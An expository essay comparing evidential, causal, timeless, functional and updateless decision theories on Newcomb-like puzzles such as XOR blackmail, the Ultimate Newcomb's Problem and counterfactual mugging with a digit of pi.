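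The obvious remedy is for the agent to stop reasoning before it works out the prediction. Drescher designed two variants to block this. In the first, the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a full simulation of the predictor before naming its choice. The proposer of one early-stopping algorithm replied that the agent could commit to one box first and produce the simulation afterwards, though the algorithm would have to be changed to choose its output in pieces. In the second variant, the rules of the game are encrypted and the simulation is the key, so the agent can't find out which game it is playing until it knows the prediction. The proposer had no good answer to this and could only suggest that the agent might decline to use what it knew.

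Proof-based agents cannot choose to ignore a proof they have found. An agent might even prove that any use of the long proof will leave it with $1,000, but Slepnev acknowledged that his formal version couldn't respond by setting the long proof aside. That version looks for the best result it can prove, and every derivation includes what it has proved about the prediction.

### The digit of pi again

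Proof-based agents avoid the trap in Drescher's game with the digit of pi. Such an agent treats what it sees in box B as an input to its program, not as a premise in its proofs. The proofs are about what `agent("full")` returns and what follows in the world program. The agent cannot prove that taking both boxes would make the digit zero, so it follows the proof-only rule without anyone having to state it.

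But the agent also can't play the game, because each policy's payoff depends on the digit. If it can't compute the digit, it can't prove an exact payoff for any policy, and Slepnev's 2011 program gives up. A commenter on the modal version suggested looking for lower bounds on the payoffs instead. But an agent that always takes both boxes is guaranteed at least $1,000, and so is one that takes both only when box B is empty. Lower bounds would give the agent no reason to leave the $1,000 when box B is full, although the policy of leaving it has an expected payoff about nine times as high.

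A halting oracle would remove the difficulty because the agent would know the digit. It would take both boxes if the digit was zero and one box if it wasn't, and would find the million every time. To choose well without the oracle, the agent would have to assign a probability of 0.1 to the digit being zero and keep that probability fixed while supposing different outputs for its own program. The commenter who proposed lower bounds said the bounds could apply to expected payoffs, but the probabilities would have to come from somewhere other than the proofs.

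## Which theories do well when something visible is a clue to a hidden fact?

In Drescher's game, a full box is a clue to a digit of pi, and an agent errs when it mistakes the clue for a way to control the digit. Three later games have a similar structure but different stakes. In each, the agent's disposition helps determine whether it gets the clue, so agents who get it with different dispositions have had different luck.

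The games distinguish between EDT, CDT, FDT and two forms of TDT. Inferential TDT uses Yudkowsky's original definition of dependence, which lets an agent infer links from everything it knows. The other form adds the proof-only rule. For that form, we assume that the agent can prove that the predictor runs its program, as it could in Drescher's game.

### The envelope and the £10 note

Stuart Armstrong simplified Drescher's game in *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* (2010). A friend called Alpha has sent the agent an envelope that is either empty or contains £1,000,000, depending on a coin toss or on whether a distant digit of pi is even. Before the agent opens it, the predictor appears, offers a £10 note, and says it predicted that the agent would refuse the note if and only if the envelope contains the million. The predictor knows what Alpha did, never lies, and always predicts correctly.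 Armstrong added that Alpha sends the envelope whether or not the predictor appears, and that the agent keeps whatever is inside.

An EDT agent refuses the £10 because, given the predictor's statement, refusing means that the envelope contains £1,000,000 and taking the note means that it is empty. If Alpha used a digit of pi, an inferential TDT agent refuses too, because it can infer from each supposed choice whether the digit is even. If Alpha tossed a coin, the same agent takes the note, because a coin toss is not a computation and so Yudkowsky's definition doesn't apply. (It would refuse in both cases if it followed Drescher in regarding the whole universe as a computer.) The stakes and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the agent's different choices count against the definition.

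The other three theories recommend taking the note. CDT holds the contents of the envelope fixed and counts the extra £10. The argument for FDT is close to one that Vladimir Nesov gave in the discussion. Let *A* be 1 if the envelope is full and 0 if it is empty. Let *t* be 1 if the agent would take the note and 0 if it would refuse, and let *O* be 1 if the predictor makes its offer. Then the agent's payoff in pounds is

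$$V(t) = 1{,}000{,}000\,A + 10\,t\,O(t, A)$$

Supposing a different *t* doesn't change *A*, but it may change *O*, because the predictor makes the offer only when its statement would be true. So *V*(1) is never lower than *V*(0), whatever rule the predictor follows. A TDT agent under the proof-only rule reaches the same answer, because it can't derive the digit from its own program.

If the predictor comes whenever it can truthfully make its statement, there are four cases:

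| | Envelope full | Envelope empty |
|---|---|---|
| Would take the note | No visit, £1,000,000 | Visit, £10 |
| Would refuse the note | Visit, £1,000,000 | No visit, nothing |

Takers average £500,005 and refusers £500,000. Every agent finds the million half the time, and its disposition affects only when the predictor comes.

One commenter correctly objected that takers never have the million when the predictor appears, and that this is one of those occasions. Nesov answered that refusing only moves the predictor's visits to occasions when the envelope is full. He compared refusing to selling a dietary supplement to people who have already won the lottery, which makes winners more common among its users but doesn't help anyone win.

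The objector also pointed out that an agent who tossed a coin to decide would do better than a taker. This is true among agents the predictor visits, where half the coin-tossers have £1,000,000 and half have £10. But over all the envelopes Alpha sends, coin-tossers average £500,002.50, £2.50 less than takers, because when a note comes with an empty envelope, they would refuse it half the time.

Another objection is that £10 is too little to risk a million for. A reader who was 95% sure that he had understood the game said he would refuse it. If refusing has a probability *ε* of securing the million, it is worth *ε* × £1,000,000, which exceeds £10 once *ε* is above one in 100,000. Armstrong replied by having the predictor return with a cheque for £100,000. This raises the threshold to one in ten, and the reader said he would take the cheque. His refusal of the £10 therefore came from doubt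 about whether he had understood the game, and doesn't support EDT.

Another reader, whose comment appears in the discussion of *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha*, wrote the game as a program and concluded that the agent should obviously refuse. In Python it would look like this:

```
def world(policy):
    full = coin_flip()
    takes = policy()
    if takes == full:
        CONTRADICTION
    return (1000000 if full else 0) + (10 if takes else 0)
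```

The program needs something in place of "CONTRADICTION", since a taker's envelope will sometimes be full. The reader suggested, for example, that the agent might get nothing in those cases. Refusers would then average £500,000 and takers £5, so FDT would recommend refusing. Under Armstrong's rule, the agent still gets its envelope, and takers do better. The right choice therefore depends on what happens when the predictor stays away, which an agent looking at a £10 note can't see.

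### A letter about termites

In Armstrong's game, following the clue costs an agent £5 on average. In a game that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Soares and Fallenstein, following the clue lets a blackmailer collect money. They call this game XOR blackmail, after the "exclusive or" in the blackmailer's rule.

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, predicts how she would respond to a letter, and sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements holds:

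- The rumour is false, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The rumour is true, and she will not pay.

The letter explains this rule. The homeowner receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

Suppose that 1% of houses with such a rumour have termites. Among 1,000 homeowners of each disposition, the costs are:

| | Receive a letter | Paid to the predictor | Termite damage | Average cost |
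|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 990, none with termites | $990,000 | $10,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | 10, all with termites | $0 | $10,000,000 | $10,000 |

If the chance of termites is *t*, a payer expects to lose $1,000,000*t* + $1,000(1 − *t*) and a refuser expects to lose $1,000,000*t*. Unless termites are certain, payers expect to lose more, and the extra money goes to the predictor. The letter is always good news for payers, who get it only when the house is sound, and always bad news for refusers, who get it only when the house has termites.

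An EDT agent pays because, once she has the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing means she has them and loses $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a predictor who knows that someone follows EDT can reliably extract money from her by sending well-designed good news. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which also defends FDT, treats the case as a decisive objection to EDT, though it allows that some readers will feel tempted to pay.

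Defenders of EDT usually answer the smoking lesion problem with the tickle defence. A person with the lesion can notice her own urge to smoke, and once she has, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT lets her smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this defence fails for the letter, because an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly. A homeowner who knows that she is the paying type can infer that her house is sound. But when she considers refusing, she still has to treat the letter as true, and then refusing implies termites. She would stop paying only if she gave paying a probability of zero, since EDT can't evaluate an act that the agent is certain not to perform. For that to happen, someone would first have to work out that refusing is right and convince her that she was going to refuse.

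CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A CDT agent who knows she will refuse can infer from the letter that she has termites, but she still refuses because paying would cost $1,000 and would not remove them. An FDT agent considers what would happen if her decision function gave a different output on receiving the letter. This would change the circumstances in which the letter is sent but not whether the house has termites, so she compares an expected loss of $10,990 if she pays with $10,000 if she refuses.

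Termites are physical, so inferential TDT gives no reason to treat them as depending on the choice, and its agent refuses to pay. Suppose instead that the homeowner owes $1,000,000 if two particular distant digits of pi are both zero, which also has a probability of 1%. Given the letter, she could then infer something about those digits from each choice, and under inferential TDT she would pay. Under the proof-only rule she would refuse in either version, because no fact about her program proves anything about termites or those digits.

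### One number in two places

CDT does well in the first two games because holding the hidden fact fixed is enough. Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013) adds a second payment that does depend on the prediction. Box A holds $1,000, and box B displays a number, 1033 in his example. A bank pays the agent $1,000,000 if the number in box B is prime. The predictor puts a prime there if it expects the agent to take only box B, and a composite (non-prime) number if it expects the agent to take both. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time.

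Separately, a lottery has drawn a random number and will pay $2,000,000 if that number is composite. The agent has played several thousand rounds in which the two numbers differed. Today the lottery's number is also 1033. The agent has two minutes and no calculator, and a runaway trolley will hit it if it tries to factor the number.

Soares restated the game in *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2021) because it is a rare case where EDT and CDT agree with each other but disagree with FDT.

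A CDT agent reasons that both numbers are already on display. Its choice can't affect either payment, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

An EDT agent also takes both, for a different reason. If the prediction is right 99.9% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, taking both boxes makes it very likely that 1033 is composite and that the lottery will pay:

$$0.999 \times \$2{,}001{,}000 + 0.001 \times \$1{,}001{,}000 = \$2{,}000{,}000$$

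Taking one box makes it very likely that 1033 is prime:

$$0.999 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + 0.001 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$1{,}001{,}000$$

An FDT agent considers what would happen under each possible output of its decision function. Changing the output changes the number in box B but not the lottery's draw. Let *c* be the probability that the lottery draws a composite number, and ignore the predictor's rare errors. Then taking one box is worth $1,000,000 + $2,000,000*c*, and taking both is worth $1,000 + $2,000,000*c*. The lottery adds the same amount to each, so taking one box is worth $999,000 more, and the agent does that.

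A commenter on Soares's version thought an FDT agent should take both boxes, since a composite number pays more than a prime. Soares replied that this assumes the two numbers would still match if the agent chose differently. Under the rules, the number in the box depends on the agent's choice, but the lottery's number doesn't. If the agent imagines taking both boxes, it should imagine a different number in box B.

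The example number, 1033, is prime, and taking a second box can't make it composite. An accurate predictor won't show 1033 to an agent that is going to take both boxes.

Inferential TDT gives the same answer as EDT here. When the agent supposes taking one box, it can infer that 1033 is prime, and when it supposes taking both, it can infer that 1033 is composite. By the original definition, whether 1033 is prime then depends on the agent's choice, so it takes both boxes to win the lottery. The proof-only rule blocks this inference. The agent recalculates the prediction and the number in the box, but not the lottery's number, and takes one box.

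### What each policy earns

One reader of Soares's version argued that the game is impossible. Suppose the lottery draws a prime and the player is an EDT agent, who takes both boxes when the numbers match and one box when they differ. If the predictor puts the same prime in box B, the agent takes both boxes and the prediction is wrong. If it puts in a composite number, the numbers differ, so the agent takes one box and the prediction is wrong again. Another commenter pointed out that the predictor can use a different prime. The agent then sees two different numbers and takes one box, as predicted.

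This repair conflicts with Yudkowsky's stipulation that the predictor's number is independent of the lottery's. With an EDT agent, the predictor has to look at the lottery's number to avoid it when it is prime. The stipulation can hold only in the weaker sense that the predictor does not influence the lottery.

The rules still leave open how often the predictor matches the lottery when it could do either. For clarity, Soares assumed that it matches whenever possible. If composite and prime draws are equally likely, and the predictor makes no errors, the average payoffs are:

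| Policy | Lottery draws a composite | Lottery draws a prime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box (FDT) | $3,000,000, numbers differ | $1,000,000, numbers match | $2,000,000 |
| Both if the numbers match, otherwise one (EDT) | $2,001,000, numbers match | $1,000,000, numbers differ | $1,500,500 |
| Always both (CDT) | $2,001,000, numbers match | $1,000, numbers differ | $1,001,000 |

For any *c*, the FDT agent averages $1,000,000 + $2,000,000*c*, the EDT agent $1,000,000 + $1,001,000*c*, and the CDT agent $1,000 + $2,000,000*c*. All three agents win the lottery equally often. The EDT agent earns less than the FDT agent on days when the lottery draws a composite number. It would have won the $2,000,000 on those days anyway, but because it is willing to take both boxes, the predictor can show it the same composite number and withhold the other $1,000,000.

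A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a mean predictor that always pays out as little as it can, and a nice one that never matches the numbers. The mean one treats an EDT agent as Soares assumed. With the nice one, the EDT agent always takes one box and does as well as the FDT agent. For predictors in between, an EDT agent averages $999,000 × *c* × *m* less than an FDT agent, where *m* is how often the predictor uses a composite lottery number when it could. Another commenter took *c* as one half and *m* as 10%, which gives the EDT agent about $1,950,000 and the FDT agent $2,000,000. As long as the predictor always plays the round and both payments go ahead, the order of the three theories never reverses, though EDT and FDT can tie.

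### When the numbers always match

All these averages assume the predictor still plays when it can't match the lottery. One of Soares's readers asked what would happen if it quietly waited until the next day instead. Then nobody would ever see two different numbers, and the reader thought an agent could act as though its choice affected the lottery's number.

*The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, a post from September 2013, had already proposed a game like this. As the agent walks up to the boxes, a flashing sign announces that an independent scenario is beginning. The predictor promises not to use the agent's answer when it simulates the agent in other problems. The post argued that the agent should take both boxes, since an agent dropped into the middle of the game with the numbers already equal need not worry about rounds in which they differ.

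The promise alone doesn't justify this. One commenter asked what stops the predictor from simulating the agent in front of that same sign. Another gave the general reason for caution, which is that a scenario's payoff counts toward the agent's overall expected payoff in proportion to the scenario's probability, and the agent's choice can change that probability. An agent that takes both boxes makes it impossible for an accurate predictor to show it a matching prime, but doesn't make composite draws any more common.

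It matters, then, what the agent gets on a day when the predictor can't produce a match. With prime and composite draws equally likely, four rules give these averages:

| When the predictor can't match the lottery | One box on a match | Both boxes on a match |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a different number, and both payments go ahead | $2,000,000 | $1,500,500 |
| It skips the round, but the lottery still pays | $1,500,000 | $1,000,500 |
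| It skips the round, and the agent gets nothing that day | $500,000 | $1,000,500 |
| It waits for a day when it can match, and the agent is paid only then | $1,000,000 | $2,001,000 |

In the first row, the agent takes one box when the numbers differ, and the predictor matches whenever it can. Under the first two rules, the agent collects its lottery winnings whatever it would do, so it should take one box. Under the last two, it gets the lottery's money only on days when it plays. Taking both boxes then means playing on the days when the lottery pays, so it should take both. According to the 2013 post, roughly, someone who takes both boxes gets into half the games and makes twice the money.

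For the third rule, the answer depends on *c*, the proportion of the lottery's numbers that are composite. Taking both boxes is better if $2,001,000*c* exceeds $1,000,000(1 − *c*), which happens when *c* is above about one third. About one in seven whole numbers near 1033 is prime, so *c* would be about six sevenths for a lottery that draws evenly from that range, well above the threshold.

An FDT agent takes one box under the first two rules and both boxes under the last two. EDT and CDT agents take both boxes whenever the numbers match, so they do well under the last two rules and badly under the first two. But FDT needs information about the rule that the other two theories don't need. If an FDT agent thought the first and third rules equally likely, it would value taking both boxes only $500 more than taking one. Yudkowsky's original wording removes this doubt, because several thousand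 earlier rounds with different numbers show that the predictor doesn't wait for a match.

### Average winnings and the agent who has seen the clue

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by the average utility its followers get when they face a problem repeatedly. They say this argument gives force to their other arguments for FDT. They imagine a parent who hopes their daughter follows FDT because she will get more of what she wants, and ask whether the correct theory of rationality could be one that parents would hide from their children.

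The evidentialist reply is that these averages include the wrong people. A commenter on *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* could not see why taking both boxes was a bad decision when 99.9% of those who did so would have $2 million and 99.9% of those who took one would have only $1 million. He was counting players who had seen the numbers match. The same count favours the EDT agent's choice in all three games:

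| Agents who have seen the clue | EDT's choice | FDT's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Refuse: £1,000,000 | Take: £10 |
| Termites | Pay: lose $1,000 | Refuse: lose $1,000,000 |
| Matching numbers | Both boxes: $2,001,000 | One box: $1,000,000 |

The averages that favour FDT include people who got no visit or letter, or saw two different numbers. An agent holding the letter knows it is not one of them, and an evidentialist sees no reason for it to care how they did. These games are also somewhat awkward for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's original problem because people in that position who do so get rich, since here the people in the agent's position who get rich are the ones who follow EDT.

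The usual answer, as in Drescher's game, is that the clue selects different people from each group. If one of the ten refusers with letters had been disposed to pay, she would still have had termites but would not have received a letter. An evidentialist can accept this and agree that paying has no effect on termites. But she thinks a choice should be judged by what to expect given one's evidence, which includes the letter.

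One commenter who answered the 99.9% argument used a simpler case to defend choosing with other situations in mind. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes are transparent and the predictor reverses its usual rule at random once in 10,000 games. An agent sees that box B is empty and box A holds $1,000. The commenter would leave the $1,000, losing it in that one game but winning $1,000,000 in each of the other 9,999. He admitted that this can sound hollow when the only game described is the one he loses. But he said that people who write puzzles choose the unlucky case because it is interesting, and he didn't want to plan for situations according to how often people discuss them. He would blame bad luck for missing the lottery's $2 million, but himself for missing the predictor's $1 million. This persuaded the person who had raised the objection, who said he had already accepted the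 reasoning for transparent boxes but had failed to apply it to the original problem.

EDT also has a problem by its own standard. Before the post arrives, an EDT homeowner would rather be someone who refuses to pay, because refusers lose $990 less on average, and she would bind herself to refuse if she could. But once the letter comes she pays, as she knew she would. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to CDT. They don't think a theory can be the correct account of rationality if, by its own standard, people should stop using it.

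Some causal decision theorists accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way, and an evidentialist can say the same. On this view, a homeowner would have done well to bind herself yesterday, before the letter arrived, but if she didn't, she faces a different choice today with better information. This defence is consistent, but it means that the predictor can keep writing to her and she can keep paying, each time for a reason she would have rejected the day before. That loss is included in the average over all homeowners but not in the comparison among letter-holders.

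### Verdicts and payoffs

Under the proof-only rule, a TDT agent makes the same choice as an FDT agent in all three games. In Drescher's game, the rule could fail for an agent that began by expecting to take both boxes. That can't happen here, because the hidden fact changes the payoff by the same amount whichever choice the agent supposes, so no probability assigned to that fact would make the agent prefer the other option.

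The rule still requires a proof that the predictor runs the agent's program. Yudkowsky's version of the last game includes only a record of correct predictions, which is not enough under a strict reading of the rule. The agent would then treat the number in box B as fixed, take both boxes in every round, and average $1,001,000 like a CDT agent. The missing proof would not affect its choice in the other two games.

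In the table below, a digit of pi fills the envelope half the time, 1% of houses have termites, and half the lottery's draws are composite. The predictor makes no errors, visits whenever it truthfully can, and matches the lottery whenever possible. The amounts are averages over all games, including games where the agent gets no clue.

| Theory | Envelope | Termites | Matching numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
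| EDT | Refuse the note: £500,000 | Pay: −$10,990 | Both boxes: $1,500,500 |
| CDT | Take the note: £500,005 | Refuse: −$10,000 | Both boxes: $1,001,000 |
| Inferential TDT | Refuse the note: £500,000 | Refuse: −$10,000 (pays if the loss depends on digits of pi) | Both boxes: $1,500,500 |
| TDT with the proof-only rule | Take the note: £500,005 | Refuse: −$10,000 | One box: $2,000,000 |
| FDT | Take the note: £500,005 | Refuse: −$10,000 | One box: $2,000,000 |

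## Should an agent plan as if it had not yet learned the mathematics?

Like FDT, updateless decision theory (UDT) compares options by the beliefs the agent held before it saw the clue. But an agent with enough time can compute a digit of pi without any clue, whereas it can't compute whether there are termites. Supporters of UDT agreed that an agent should plan as though it had not yet made its observations, but disagreed about whether it should also plan as though it had not yet done the calculation.

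### Worlds as programs

Wei Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), asking what decision program an artificial agent should have. This program, *S*, receives a string *X* containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a string *Y*, its decision. The designer also gives *S* a list of programs that describe the ways the world might be, any of which may call *S* as a subroutine.

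To evaluate an output, the agent works out how each world program would run if *S* returned it. A program that calls *S* with the input *X* receives *Y* at that point, and the rest of its run follows from there. The choice also affects programs that call some other function with the same outputs as *S*, or one that returns only the first bit of what *S* returns. No agent can trace all of this exactly, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies probabilities. The agent returns the *Y* that maximizes

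$$\sum_{E} P_Y(E_1, E_2, \dots)\; U(E_1, E_2, \dots)$$

where *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on are complete runs of the world programs, and *P*ᵧ is how likely the subroutine thinks each combination of runs would be if *S* returned *Y*. Dai left open how the subroutine works.

The agent can learn even though the formula has no step for revising probabilities, because the best plan can itself respond to what the agent observes. In one of Dai's examples, the agent draws balls from an urn that holds five red and five white. Before each draw it states a probability of red, and it is scored on how much probability it gave to the colour that came up. The function with the best average score over all possible orders returns the share of red among the balls still in the urn. After one red ball it returns 4/9, as Bayes' rule would.

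The 2009 version chooses an output only for the input it has received. This is a problem if, for example, two copies receive the inputs 1 and 2 and win a prize only by giving different answers, because neither can settle its answer without the other's. In February 2010 Dai corrected this with a version that first chooses the best complete table of inputs and outputs, without using the input it received, and then gives the output listed for that input.

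### Drescher's game without a rule about proofs

In the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Dai wrote Drescher's game as a world program. Without the bonus for a zero, it amounts to this:

```
def world(i):                        # i is the position in pi
    E = (pi_digit(i) == 0)
    D = (predict(S, i, "full") == "only B")
    if D != E:                       # exactly one is true
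        return 1000000 if S(i, "full") == "only B" else 1001000
    return 0 if S(i, "empty") == "only B" else 1000
```

The agent looks for the *S* with the highest average return, assigning a probability of 0.1 to the digit being zero. Taking only a full box B is worth about nine times as much as taking both, so it leaves the $1,000 behind. The agent sets aside the input "full" while making this comparison, so it never has the premise that exactly one of *D* and *E* is true, and can't derive the digit from its choice. It reaches the answer that the proof-only rule was meant to secure, and we don't need to ask how it learned anything.

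Drescher called the solution elegant but suspected that writing the program this way assumed what it was supposed to show. Someone could instead write the third line with a constant function *S1*, identical to *S*, inside the predictor. If *S1* takes only a full box, the predictor's answer is fixed whatever *S* returns, and *S* should take both boxes. The two programs pay the same for the output that *S* actually gives. They differ only in what would happen if *S* gave a different output, and Drescher thought that a decision theory should determine that itself. He agreed that Dai's version was the right one but wanted to know why.

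Dai replied that *S* stood for the agent's actual code, and that the agent learns which world program it is in from the predictor's explanation of the game, which is part of its input. His 2009 definition gives a fuller answer. Because *S1* always returns what *S* returns, a different output of *S* also has consequences for *S1*, however the programmer labels the two. But the agent finds those consequences through its mathematical intuition, which Dai had left as an open problem.

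### Red or green

Yudkowsky's game of red or green troubled TDT because the agent's inference about the correct colour changed whenever it leaned towards a different answer. Dai's program for the game avoids this by scoring each policy against both colours. In slightly tidied form it reads:

```
def world(colour):
    if predict(S, "you're wrong") == colour:
        answer = S("")               # the predictor says nothing
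    else:
        answer = S("you're wrong")
    return "live" if answer == colour else "die"
```

With two possible answers to each of two inputs, the agent has four policies:

| Answer to "you're wrong" | Answer to silence | If red is correct | If green is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Silence, lives | Bad news, dies |
| Red | Green | Silence, dies | Bad news, dies |
| Green | Green | Bad news, dies | Silence, lives |
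| Green | Red | Bad news, dies | Silence, dies |

An agent that gives the same answer in both situations lives half the time, and one that gives different answers always dies. If the agent hears nothing, it can infer that its answer to the bad news would have been right, so it should give the same answer now.

Some readers proposed tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee. An agent that tosses the coin when it hears the news survives half of those games. But then it can no longer learn anything useful from silence, because it doesn't know which colour its simulated self picked, so it also survives only half of the games in which it hears nothing. Its overall chance of survival is still one half.

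Dai also considered a harsher predictor, which simulates the agent hearing the news and then defines whatever colour the agent picks as the wrong one. Every deterministic policy then leads to death, so all four have the same value and UDT may return any of them. Dai regarded this as an ordinary solution to a problem in which the agent dies anyway. Choosing by a coin flip that the predictor could not foresee would save the agent half the time.

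### A coin made of mathematics

In all these programs the agent can't compute the hidden fact. Vladimir Nesov removed that limit in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), starting from a game with an ordinary coin. A predictor tosses the coin and, if it lands tails, asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. An agent that has just learned of tails gains nothing by paying. UDT pays, because by the agent's starting beliefs the policy is worth

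$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \$10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times \$100 = \$4{,}950$$

and refusing is worth nothing.

Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even and would have paid $10,000 if it were odd. An uncomputed fact used this way is called a logical coin. The digit is 8, so this coin has come up even. If an agent started out thinking odd and even equally likely, the policy of paying is still worth $4,950 by those starting probabilities, and paying is the better policy whenever the starting probability of odd is above 1/101. But once the agent has worked out the digit, it knows that there is no possible world in which it receives the $10,000.

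An objector suggested that the agent compute the digit and pay only if it was odd. The agent would then never lose money, because the predictor doesn't ask for any when the digit is odd. The objector thought the agent could still win, since if the digit was odd, a simulation of the agent would compute "odd" and pay, and the real agent would collect $10,000. Nesov answered that this simulation addresses the wrong question, because the predictor needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were even.

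Nesov illustrated the right question with the next digit, which is 5. If the agent's program contains the line "if the digit is odd, pay", the predictor replaces the test with "false", as if the digit were even, and runs the altered program. The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent gets nothing. The same operation works for a physical coin, where the predictor changes the agent's record of how the coin landed. Nesov wanted to overturn the intuition that a coin could have landed differently but a logical truth could not have been different.

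Dai asked whether an agent should also pay if the coin was the parity of the number 0. He concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even, so what the predictor computes depends on the details of its program. An agent that knew those details could rewrite itself to get the money, but no single rewrite would work for every predictor. Dai also gave a simpler example. If 3 × 3 were 8, then 13 × 3 might seem to be 38, because schoolroom multiplication uses 3 × 3 as a step, but a machine that multiplies in binary may never take that step.

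Nesov replied that some facts are easier to isolate than others. An agent's knowledge of a distant digit of pi enters its program at one place, while the evenness of small numbers affects nearly everything it does. The digit is therefore a better logical coin than the evenness of 0, but the predictor must still find where that knowledge enters the agent's program, and there may be no single such place.

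Dai then found a reason to pay that doesn't assume a mathematical truth could have been false. If the predictor runs altered copies of the agent, an agent that calculates that the digit is even can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent itself is a copy altered to get that result. The agent should therefore act as though it doesn't know the digit. If the predictor works some other way, this argument gives the agent no reason to distrust its arithmetic.

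### What should be written on the other test sheet?

Nesov later described a problem called Counterfactual Calculation, in which an agent must answer on a test whether a complicated formula *Q* comes to an even number. The agent can't work it out and has no reason to favour either answer, but it has a calculator that is right 99% of the time and errs at random. The calculator shows "even", so the agent writes "even". The predictor then asks the agent to decide what would be written on the test sheet if the calculator had shown "odd" for the same formula.

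One can argue for "even" again. *Q* has the same value whatever the calculator shows, and the agent is 99% sure that it is even, so if the calculator had shown "odd", it would probably have been wrong. This argument follows the principle suggested by Yudkowsky's three calculators, that one should hold a sum fixed when imagining a different display.

UDT gives the opposite answer. By the agent's starting beliefs, there are four possibilities:

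| | Calculator shows "even" | Calculator shows "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* is even | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| *Q* is odd | 0.5% | 49.5% |

The agent's instruction takes effect in the right-hand column, where *Q* is odd 99 times out of 100. An agent that writes "even" on its own sheet and orders "odd" on the other is right in 99% of all cases, while an agent that puts "even" on both is right in only half.

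After seeing "even", one reader was 99% sure that *Q* was even, in which case his instruction would affect the 1% of worlds where the calculator erred. He gave a 1% chance to *Q* being odd, in which case it would affect 99% of worlds. Multiplying each probability by the share of worlds affected gives the same result, so the two answers tied. He chose "odd" because he preferred being wrong in 1% of worlds to a 1% chance of being wrong in 99% of them. He had used the display to revise his belief about *Q*, whereas the updateless agent keeps its original probability of one half and so finds the choice easy.

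Another reader thought the answer depended on what the predictor had changed. If it had only altered the letters on the display, *Q* would be as likely to be even as before, and the agent should say "even". If the calculator had worked normally and produced "odd", the agent should say "odd". In Nesov's version the calculator works normally, but the altered-display case may explain why "even" sounds so natural.

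Nesov then strengthened the evidence. Suppose the agent has used a method that fails once in a trillion, such as a carefully checked proof, to find that *Q* is even. In the other situation, it had only an old calculator, which is wrong one time in ten and showed "odd". The updateless answer is still to write "odd", despite the proof, because under the agent's starting beliefs *Q* is odd in 90% of the cases where the old calculator shows "odd".

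The reader's way of counting now strongly favors "even" instead of giving a tie. The weight for "even" is the near certainty that *Q* is even multiplied by the 10% of worlds where the calculator then errs, while the weight for "odd" is one trillionth multiplied by 90%. Nesov concluded that knowledge, including logical knowledge, seems to apply only to the event that produced it.

If *Q* is odd, some agent could still obtain a mistaken proof that it is even and give the instruction, because proofs have a one-in-a-trillion chance of error. If proofs never failed, no such agent could exist, and the predictor would have to consider what the agent would do with a proof that can't exist. It would then face the same difficulty as in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi.

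### Writing a program that will know more

The strongest reason to ignore learned mathematics comes from the agent's own earlier point of view. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) imagines an agent that must write another program to play counterfactual mugging on its behalf:

1. The agent can't compute the millionth digit of pi, but the program it writes will be able to.
2. The only thing the agent has to decide is whether its program will pay when the predictor asks.
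3. A program that pays gives the agent a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. An agent that thinks the two equally likely wants this bet, so it writes a program that pays.

An agent that would refuse to pay once it knew the digit therefore has a reason to replace itself beforehand with one that would pay. UDT was supposed to make such commitments unnecessary. To keep that advantage here, the agent would have to keep its original probabilities for mathematical statements permanently, and pay even when the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Agent Simulates Predictor also supports planning from the original probabilities, since an agent in that problem loses money by using a result it can work out.

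### How much ignorance, and whose?

Dai doubted that anyone could say how far back the agent should go. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) concerns an agent that wants only paperclips. A predictor has found that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and has therefore given the agent control of a universe that can produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the universe could have produced 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and a rival that wants only staples would have controlled it. After the agent checks the digit, the rival asks for control of the universe, arguing that both would have agreed to exchange control before they knew the digit.

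The rival is right that they would have agreed to an exchange before knowing the digit. The agent would then have expected 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips with an exchange and 5 × 10⁹ without one. Now that it knows the digit, it would lose 10¹⁰ paperclips by exchanging and gain none. Dai asked whether an agent that ought to honour this imaginary agreement ought also to honour one it would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. But if the agent ought to refuse now, it is hard to see why it should have agreed to the same exchange before computing the digit.

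He compared this with two people who are building an AI together and want it to serve both their goals. They can fix the weight of each goal now, before they know how efficiently the AI can serve either one, or let the AI set the weights by a formal bargaining procedure once it knows more. The first option may give weights that look wrong later, and the second may miss a trade that both people would have welcomed in advance.

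One commenter proposed that the agent should set aside only knowledge that the two parties don't share. With a physical coin, the agent and its counterpart have seen different results, so they need a plan that covers both results. But both can compute the digit of pi and will get the same answer, so the agent can use it and keep the universe. This rule is attractive because it limits what the agent must set aside, so nobody has to pretend not to know that 1 + 1 = 2.

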